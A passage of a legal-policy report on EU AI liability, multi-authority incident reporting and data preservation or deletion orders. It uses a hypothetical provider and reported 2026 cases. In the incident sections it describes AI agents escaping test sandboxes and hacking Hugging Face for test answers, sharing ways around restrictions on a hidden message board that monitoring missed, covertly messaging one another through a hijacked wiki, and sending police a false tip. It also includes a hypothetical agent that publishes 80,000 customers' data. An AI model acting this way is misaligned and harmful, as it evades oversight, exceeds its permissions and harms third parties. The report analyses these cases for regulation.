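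A directive binds member states, not companies, so an injured person in a country that is late in transposing it cannot enforce it directly against the example provider. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The man with the overdose might therefore get a disclosure order in Germany but not in a country that has still not transposed the directive by 2028.

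Countries that meet the deadline may also adopt different rules. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases, according to Reed Smith, although the directive does not expressly allow this. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new disclosure duty goes beyond its existing rules.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused an AI system's harmful output. It could have helped people with losses that the product rules exclude, such as discrimination. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

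On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it. Socialists and Greens called for a new law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover the testing and development of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes a growing debate over harm that AI agents cause before release.

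The product liability rules leave a gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. If an individual lost files in a similar incident, the developer could argue in its defence that it had not yet placed the model on the market or put it into service.

A new fault-based law could close that gap, but it would also make test records more important, because fault often depends on what a company knew. If the law penalised only known risks, companies would have a stronger reason not to look for them. To avoid this, the law would have to treat a failure to run reasonable tests as a fault in itself.

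## Reporting an incident to several authorities

If one of the example provider's agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, several laws would require the provider or the company affected to report the incident within hours or days, to different authorities and with different details.

### An evaluation reaches a real server

Suppose that on Tuesday 16 March 2027, two weeks after the release, the company tests how well its model can hack. The model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The company has switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The agent finds a way onto the internet, exploits an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program and enters the server of a European parcel company with 400 employees. It then posts the names, addresses and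 telephone numbers of 80,000 customers on a public website.

| Time | Event | Deadlines that start |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 | The agent breaks in and posts the file | None, because nobody knows |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | An engineer notices strange traffic | None yet, but the company must investigate at once |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | Logs confirm the break-in and show one file with 5,000 customer records | The provider's, under the GDPR and the Code |
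| Tuesday, 12:00 | The provider phones the parcel company and sends proof | The parcel company's, under the GDPR and NIS2 |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The provider tells the maker of the file-transfer program | The maker's, under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday, 10:00 | The provider finds a user's saved chat threatening a woman whose address was in the file | The provider's, under Article 18 of the DSA |

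No EU law clearly requires the provider's noon call to the parcel company, although it is probably the most useful message of the week. The GDPR requires a processor to alert its controller to a breach, but the example provider is not the parcel company's processor. Without the call, the parcel company might spend days looking for a human hacker. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026, but it learned who was responsible only when OpenAI came forward. OpenAI published its account five days after Hugging Face's.

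### What each law requires

The parcel company is the controller for its customers' data, so it must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The EDPB's guidance on data breaches treats a company as aware once an outsider has given it clear evidence, so the 72 hours start at noon on Tuesday and include nights and weekends. The company can send any missing facts later. It must also tell the customers if the breach puts them at high risk, which is likely for anyone who keeps their address secret.

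The example provider should also notify its own data protection authority, because its agent took parcel customers' data and published them during a test the company had designed, and the company's logs now contain a copy. The provider might argue that it has no GDPR duty because nobody there decided to collect the data. But an unnecessary notification takes a few hours of work, whereas failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to 2% of turnover.

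NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, covers larger postal and courier companies. The parcel company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. NIS2 also lists search engines and cloud services, so it may cover the example provider. If it does, the provider would only have to report incidents that significantly affect its own services, and the chatbot kept running. The provider would probably have had to report if the agent had shut down the chatbot.

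Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They have to send a warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72. It is unclear whether this duty covers the maker of the file-transfer program, because the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor" and its recitals exclude flaws found through good-faith testing. An agent that escapes from a test fits neither description well. The maker should report the flaw anyway, because it is as dangerous to other customers whoever found it first.

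For signatories of the Code of Practice, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights.

The time limits run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. Publishing the customer records may also breach fundamental rights rules, but the five-day limit for cyberattacks expires first, on Sunday 21 March. These limits are maximums. The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", so a provider that has the main facts on Tuesday should not wait until Sunday.

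Article 18 of the DSA applies on Thursday because the provider hosts a saved chat that suggests a threat to someone's life, not because of the break-in itself. The provider must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned, and should not wait to finish its other reports first.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline in this case | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
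| GDPR | The parcel company and probably the provider | Data protection authority | Friday 19 March, 12:00 and 11:00 respectively | Kind of breach, approximate number of people and records, likely consequences, countermeasures |
| NIS2 | The parcel company | National cybersecurity response team or authority | Wednesday 17 March, 12:00; Friday 19 March, 12:00; final report by 19 April | At first, whether someone may have acted unlawfully and whether other countries are affected; later, severity, impact and cause |
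| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of the file-transfer program | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Wednesday 17 March, 14:00; Friday 19 March, 14:00; final report 14 days after a fix is available | Affected product, nature of the flaw, what users can do |
| Code of Practice | The provider | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Sunday 21 March; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role, corrective measures; later, the root cause |
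| DSA, Article 18 | The provider, as host of the saved chat | Police or judicial authorities | Thursday 18 March, promptly | All relevant information available |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what the Code asks for. The Commission published a matching template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The three companies send at least seven formal reports about one break-in by Sunday, not counting the call to the police.

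### The incidents of 2026

All of these duties start with awareness of the incident, and real cases suggest that awareness can come very late. OpenAI's test at Hugging Face used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with the safety filters off. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents used an unknown flaw to leave the sandbox and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

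Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes the events before the breach, drawing on a talk by two OpenAI employees. Several copies of the model had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared ways of getting around restrictions. OpenAI reset the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system had missed all this, and staff had found the board only through an unrelated outage about two months later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded in its technical report that it had failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

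Another group of OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026 and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company has since filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

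Anthropic said at the end of July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Commission officials told reporters that Anthropic and a second company had informed them of the incidents before making them public (Euronext). On 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police objected that the company had taken two months to detect and report it.

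A false tip to a European police force would fit none of the Code's four categories unless it led to harm, such as a search of an innocent person's home. The wiki case doesn't fit them either, since nobody has shown measurable damage. This gap matters because the AI Office may learn more about future risks from a model that quietly exceeds its limits than from an ordinary data leak.

Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident also give it some reason not to look for incidents. The GDPR partly counters this by requiring adequate security, which includes the ability to notice breaches. Signatories to the Code are expected to follow media reports, research and incident databases, and to let users and other companies report incidents. If the example provider's engineer had dismissed the strange traffic on Tuesday and another had found the file in June, the company would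 still have to explain the three-month delay.

### What the Commission asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October the Commission turned to the incidents. According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

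According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

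The example provider can use these questions as a checklist. Answering them in the incident report may avoid a second round of letters, although the AI Office can always ask for more information.

### Accidents with a model that is not yet on the market

It is disputed whether the AI Act's reporting duty covers the Hugging Face breach. Küsters thinks it probably does not, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market and Article 55 applies to models already on it. OpenAI said the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model it had never released.

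The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, replies that OpenAI had to report incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol because the model was on sale in Europe. That argument covers the Hugging Face incident but would not cover a test that used only unreleased models.

Two other arguments for a broad duty are stronger. Recital 115 of the AI Act calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (quoted on ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*). The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A provider would reply that a recital cannot create a duty the articles lack, and that "testing in real-world conditions" means planned trials with real users, which seems the more natural reading.

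Another theory, from the people who spoke to Bloomberg, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This may be easier to prove than a failure to report, because the companies did inform the Commission. But the same objection about unreleased models applies, and legal experts had already raised it in October.

The example provider has an easier case, because its agent ran on the model it released on 1 March. The answer would probably be the same if the agent had run on an update still in testing, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat versions developed from the same large training run as one model. The question would fully arise only for a successor trained from scratch. Even then, a signatory should report, because the Code's commitments cover development before and after release. Küsters recommends that the Commission settle the matter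 through the Code or guidance, and notes that independent aviation bodies investigate accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

American law leaves a similar gap for a different reason. Arnold and Llerena examined the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of their four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach arguably met none of them. The Code's category for cyberattacks is much easier to apply, since a provider can recognise a cyberattack without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

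### Whether an early report can count against the company

By Tuesday morning, the example provider has found one file with 5,000 records. If it reports that number and later finds 80,000, the parcel company's lawyer could present the first report as an attempt to play down the damage. But the provider would miss the deadline if it waited until it was sure.

Legal protection for companies that report incidents varies. Under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, but the contents of the notification are not protected. Germany's data protection act goes further by requiring a company's consent before authorities can use its GDPR notification in fine proceedings against it. According to the Code's recitals, a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Code is voluntary and its recitals do not bind courts. The AI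 Office can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect information.

The best protection is to make clear what each number covers. For example, "At least 5,000 records; we are still examining 40 other files" remains accurate if the company later finds more. The first report should separate what the logs show from what the staff suspect. It should leave out theories about why the model did it, and the Code doesn't require the root cause at that stage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar order for American law, with a bare notice first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the problem.

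They also warn that badly designed duties can discourage testing. If a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum for that assessment, it benefits from testing less. The example provider can't easily do this, because the Code requires it to test for cyberattacks with the filters off. But it still decides how thoroughly to test the model, so the AI Office should not treat a company that tests thoroughly and reports an accident more harshly than one that never has anything to report.

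### Passing a report to another authority

The provider should assume the authorities will share information. NIS2 requires a cybersecurity authority to inform the data protection authority if it finds that a company's violations of the directive may involve a personal data breach. If the data protection authority then fines the company, the cybersecurity authority cannot also fine it for the same conduct.

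The confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the AI Act does not stop the AI Office from using an incident report in its own enforcement. Arnold and Llerena note that the Commission and member states may also share confidential information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. It is less clear to what extent the AI Office may share a report with a data protection authority. The EDPB has requested a legal basis for such exchanges, but the request is still unresolved.

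The example provider should therefore keep one dated record of facts and write every report from it, so that authorities comparing the reports find the same times and numbers. The reports should still differ in detail. A data protection authority does not need to know how the flaw in the file-transfer program works, and until the maker fixes the flaw, each extra copy of that description could help an attacker. None of the reports needs the customers' names.

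### The single reporting point

The data part of the Digital Omnibus would create a single online entry point, run by ENISA, for incident reports. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that the entry point would take reports under the GDPR, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity rules for financial firms (DORA) and its rules on electronic identity (eIDAS). The proposal would also limit GDPR notifications to serious breaches. The Council's position of October 2026 also covers cyber reporting, and both the proposal and the Council's position contain the 96-hour deadline.

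The parcel company would benefit most. It could file its GDPR and NIS2 notifications together, reducing its reports from seven to six. The two deadlines now expire at the same time, but under the change NIS2 would still require notification by noon on Friday, while the GDPR would allow until noon on Saturday. To send one report, the company would have to meet the Friday deadline.

The example provider would gain much less, since the portal would not cover the AI Act. It could notify its data protection authority through the portal but would still have to report separately to the AI Office, with a different deadline and template. Adding the AI Act to the portal looks like an easy improvement, as it would not change anyone's rights.

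Other differences would remain even with a single portal. According to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, NIS2 requirements vary between member states, and the Commission is only now consulting on common templates. The portal would also collect descriptions of unrepaired flaws from companies across Europe, making it an attractive target for hackers. And it would deliver reports without coordinating the authorities' replies, so the data protection authority could tell the provider to delete its copy of the customer records while the AI Office asked for the logs containing them to find out how the agent escaped.

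A narrower solution already exists for high-risk AI systems, which have their own reporting duty under Article 73 of the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a bank that reports an incident under DORA must file a second report under the AI Act only if the incident affects fundamental rights (Mondaq). The guidance does not cover general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). A similar rule for them could let the AI Office accept a NIS2 or GDPR report as the first notice of a cyberattack and ask the provider only for missing information, chiefly the model's role and the state of its safeguards.

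## Responding to orders to preserve, disclose or delete data

After the break-in at the parcel company in March 2027, the example provider holds logs containing the records of 80,000 customers. The AI Office may want the logs to learn how the agent escaped, a court may want them as evidence, and a data protection authority may want the customer records deleted. Each can issue orders, but their powers differ.

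### Who can order what

| Who | Keep | Hand over | Stop or delete | Highest fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission under the DSA, for very large services | Documents it needs to check compliance | Information, databases, algorithms | Changes to the service | 1% of worldwide turnover for records, 6% for changes |
| Commission and AI Office under the AI Act | No express power | Documents, information, access to the model and its source code | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | 3% or €15 million |
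| Data protection authority | Restriction instead of erasure, in some cases | Any personal data and information it needs | Ban on processing, erasure | 4% or €20 million |
| Civil court in a copyright case | Evidence, by description, samples or seizure | Specified evidence the company controls | Injunction, destruction of infringing copies | Set by national law |
| Criminal investigators, under the EU's e-evidence rules | Specified data for 60 days | Data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | None under these rules | 2% |

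The Commission's powers over general-purpose models come from Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the answers to an information request are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk.

None of the three articles lets the Commission tell a provider to keep records that it has not yet requested. A request works much like a legal hold, because a provider that then deletes a listed record can no longer answer completely and risks a fine. But the provider has done nothing wrong if a chat log expired on schedule the day before the request. By contrast, Article 72 of the DSA lets the Commission order a very large service to retain documents before it has decided whether to investigate.

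Data protection authorities can act without a complaint. In a 2024 case about the Hungarian municipality of Újpest, the Court of Justice held that they can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it.

In copyright cases, Directive 2004/48 lets courts secure evidence before a lawsuit begins. They can act without first hearing the company if there is a demonstrable risk that evidence will be destroyed. A newspaper could easily argue this against a company that publishes a 30-day deletion schedule. The newspaper must then sue within a set period, or the company can have the order lifted.

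The e-evidence rules, which have applied since 18 August 2026, let investigators in one member state send orders directly to online services in another. They probably cover chatbots that store their users' conversations.

### The documents about Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could use its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

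On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. This extended an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive. The formal investigation followed on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

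Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), X's lead authority under the GDPR, was already examining the same system. In April 2025 it had opened an inquiry into whether X lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' public posts (Data Protection Commission, 2025). In February 2026 it opened another into the sexualised images (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

None of these proceedings appears to have ended. On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still treated the Commission's investigation as undecided. The DPC has obtained some results by other means. In November, at the DPC's request, X stopped training models on information about third parties gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. On 4 December the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence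 tools* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages.

X has therefore not had to choose between keeping and deleting the posts, but it might have to if the DPC finds the training unlawful and orders X to erase them. The retention order covers "data relating to" Grok, which could include the training set. A sensible reading would avoid the conflict, because Article 72 covers only documents needed to check compliance with the DSA, and the Commission is examining how X deployed Grok. A description of the training data should therefore usually be enough. X could ask the Commission to confirm this in writing before it deletes anything.

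The images are harder to deal with because the Commission needs to know how many there were, who saw them and when X reacted, while the people in them want them deleted. X can remove an image from public view at once and keep the prompt, the time and a hash of the image. For images of children, it should pass the evidence to the police or a hotline, because a retention order does not clearly protect a company that possesses illegal material.

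Internal documents matter more than usual in this case. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission must therefore use emails and drafts to find out what X knew. The investigation is still open, so the Commission would be unwise to let the retention order lapse when it expires on 31 December 2026.

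### The deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York. They allege, among other things, that people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying, which makes users' conversations potential evidence. OpenAI would have deleted some of those conversations under its usual 30-day rule.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told the court whether it had taken such steps or would do so. Wang then ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law required deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

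In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence for their claim that people who copy articles delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI had already kept tens of billions of conversations, which the publishers could sample, and it estimated that compliance would take months of engineering. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

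The publishers were right that a sample of the chats people keep cannot show what is in the chats they delete. But this justified keeping a sample of the deleted chats, not all of them. If one deleted chat in 1,000 contained a publisher's text, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 100 such chats, enough to estimate the rate to within 0.02 percentage points.

Wang told the parties in May that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports, and they later negotiated its end. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October, ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European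 Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

OpenAI had thus kept Europeans' deleted chats for up to 136 days longer than it had promised. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it stored the logs separately and only a small legal and security team could access them. OpenAI confirms that it no longer has to keep the European chats but gives no date for deleting them. The European exception does not cover accounts linked to about 90 website domains, at least two of them Spanish. OpenAI must preserve their logs wherever the user is.

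The dispute then moved to disclosure. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld an order to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised logs, including conversations that did not involve their works, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that the court found sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the parties may use the material.

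In July 2026 the publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They accuse it of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

### Why a foreign order carries less weight under the GDPR

Article 48 of the GDPR covers orders from non-EU courts and authorities that require a company to transfer or disclose personal data. Such an order is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company can still rely on the GDPR's other grounds for transfers. Under the EDPB's guidelines on Article 48, final since June 2025, it therefore needs both a legal basis for the disclosure and a ground for sending the data abroad. Without an international agreement, the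 order itself provides neither the legal basis nor the ground for transfer.

Wang's order of May 2025 only required OpenAI to keep data, so Article 48 did not squarely apply. But storing data is also processing, which needs a legal basis under Article 6, and an American order does not count as a legal obligation there. OpenAI could instead argue that it had a legitimate interest in obeying an American court, and rely on the exception to erasure for legal claims, which is not limited to claims in European courts. Both arguments require the storage to be necessary, and it is hard to see why a lawsuit about news articles made it necessary to keep all Europeans' deleted chats, including those about illness or divorce. Keeping a sample would have been much easier to defend.

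In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure even when foreign law forbids it, although they should take foreign interests into account. A provider with users in the US and the EU may therefore face a direct conflict between a US order and EU law that neither legal system will resolve for it.

The example provider can still prepare. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. Their advice is meant for American employers and their lawyers, but it suits a European provider even better. If the provider can separate its European logs on the day a foreign order arrives, it can ask the judge to exclude them immediately instead of after four months.

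### An order to keep and a request to delete

Anna Berg asked the example provider on 10 May 2027 to erase her name and diagnosis, which appear in her neighbour's chat of 3 May. Suppose that on 24 May the newspaper that published the clinic article obtains a court order in its own member state. The company must preserve every answer since the release that drew on the newspaper's articles, including the neighbour's. It should take these steps in order:

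1. Work out the scope. The company searches its logs for chats in which it fetched the newspaper's pages, finds 4,000, and stops deletion for those alone. Ordinary chats from before late April have already expired.
2. Identify the legal basis. An order from a member state's court creates a legal obligation, and Article 17(3) of the GDPR suspends Berg's right to erasure as far as the order reaches. The exception in Article 9 for legal claims covers her diagnosis. A letter from the newspaper's lawyer would create no such obligation, and the company would have to justify the hold as a legitimate interest.
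3. Restrict the records instead of erasing them. The company moves the chats to a separate store that only a few named lawyers can open, and uses them for nothing else. It carries out the rest of Berg's request as planned, because the order does not cover the training pages or the output filter.
4. Tell the person. By 10 June the company must explain to Berg what it is keeping and why, and that she can complain to the authority or go to court. It should add when it will review the hold. If the neighbour has deleted the chat, the neighbour should hear the same.
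5. Tell both authorities. The company informs the court that one chat contains health data about someone who wants it erased, and proposes to mask her name in any copy the newspaper receives. If the data protection authority has taken up her case, the company sends it the court order.
6. Release the records when the hold ends. If the court sets no other period and the newspaper has not sued by 24 June, the company can have the order lifted. It should then delete the chats at once, because their 30 days ran out long ago, and tell Berg.

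The GDPR does not require a company to report every legal hold to the data protection authority, which probably would not want thousands of such notices. The fifth step matters most when the authority has already issued a binding deletion order. The company cannot then simply follow the court's order, since it can be fined up to 4% of its turnover for ignoring the authority. It should ask the authority to postpone the deletion and, if the authority refuses, ask a national court to suspend it. Until one of them answers, keeping a locked copy is the better choice, because a deleted chat cannot be restored.

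A leak of Berg's diagnosis would be just as irreversible, but the risk is small for one chat that three lawyers can open. It is much larger for 300 million conversations, so a company that receives a blanket order should challenge it.

### Deleting a whole model

A data protection authority can order a company to delete more than a single record. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 lists possible responses to a model trained unlawfully: a fine, a temporary limit on processing, and erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, of the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether the company can fix the problem, for example by retraining.

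Under the opinion, the unlawful training does not affect the model's later use if the company has made the model anonymous. If personal data remain in the weights, the consequences of the unlawful training depend on the case. Another company that uses the model should check whether its developer trained it lawfully.

The best-known deletion orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models trained on its users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without parental consent. These were narrow systems that a company could replace. Destroying a general-purpose model would also take away a service that millions of people and many businesses use, so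 an authority would find it much harder to show that the order was proportionate.

No data protection authority in the EU appears to have ordered a company to delete a large general-purpose model. Authorities have preferred to stop the processing of personal data. Italy's authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT returned to Italy about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. In 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court over Grok's training, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' posts from that spring and summer.

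A copyright court might try to order a provider to destroy a model's weights. If weights that reproduce song lyrics are a copy of those lyrics, as the Munich court held in the GEMA case, Directive 2004/48 lets a rightholder ask for that copy to be destroyed. The court must weigh the seriousness of the infringement and the interests of third parties, and a filter or a licence would usually be a milder remedy.

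If a data protection authority nevertheless ordered the example provider in August 2028 to delete its model, the family of the man who took a double dose of medicine that May would need the same version for its expert's tests, and the AI Office might be evaluating it too. The GDPR does not expressly forbid such an order. The AI Office could not overrule the authority, and the AI Act's strongest measures, withdrawal and recall, take a model off the market without destroying it.

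An erasure order has to respect the exceptions in Article 17(3) of the GDPR, including the one for legal claims. An authority can protect people almost as well by banning all use of the model and letting the company keep one sealed copy. The copy also preserves the authority's own evidence that its decision was right. If the company deleted the weights and then appealed, nobody could test whether the model had memorised personal data.

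A sealed copy of the model is cheap to store. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary disk. The company would also have to keep the system's instructions, filter settings and search configuration, because the weights alone may not reproduce the answer that the man received. A court-appointed expert could hold the copy so that the company cannot use it in the meantime.

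A European authority could adopt a clause common in FTC orders, which lets a company keep material it needs as evidence in pending litigation and requires it to delete that material once the need ends. The clause could name the lawsuit, who keeps the copy and the date of the next review. If the order has no such clause, the example provider should ask for one before it asks a court to annul the whole order.
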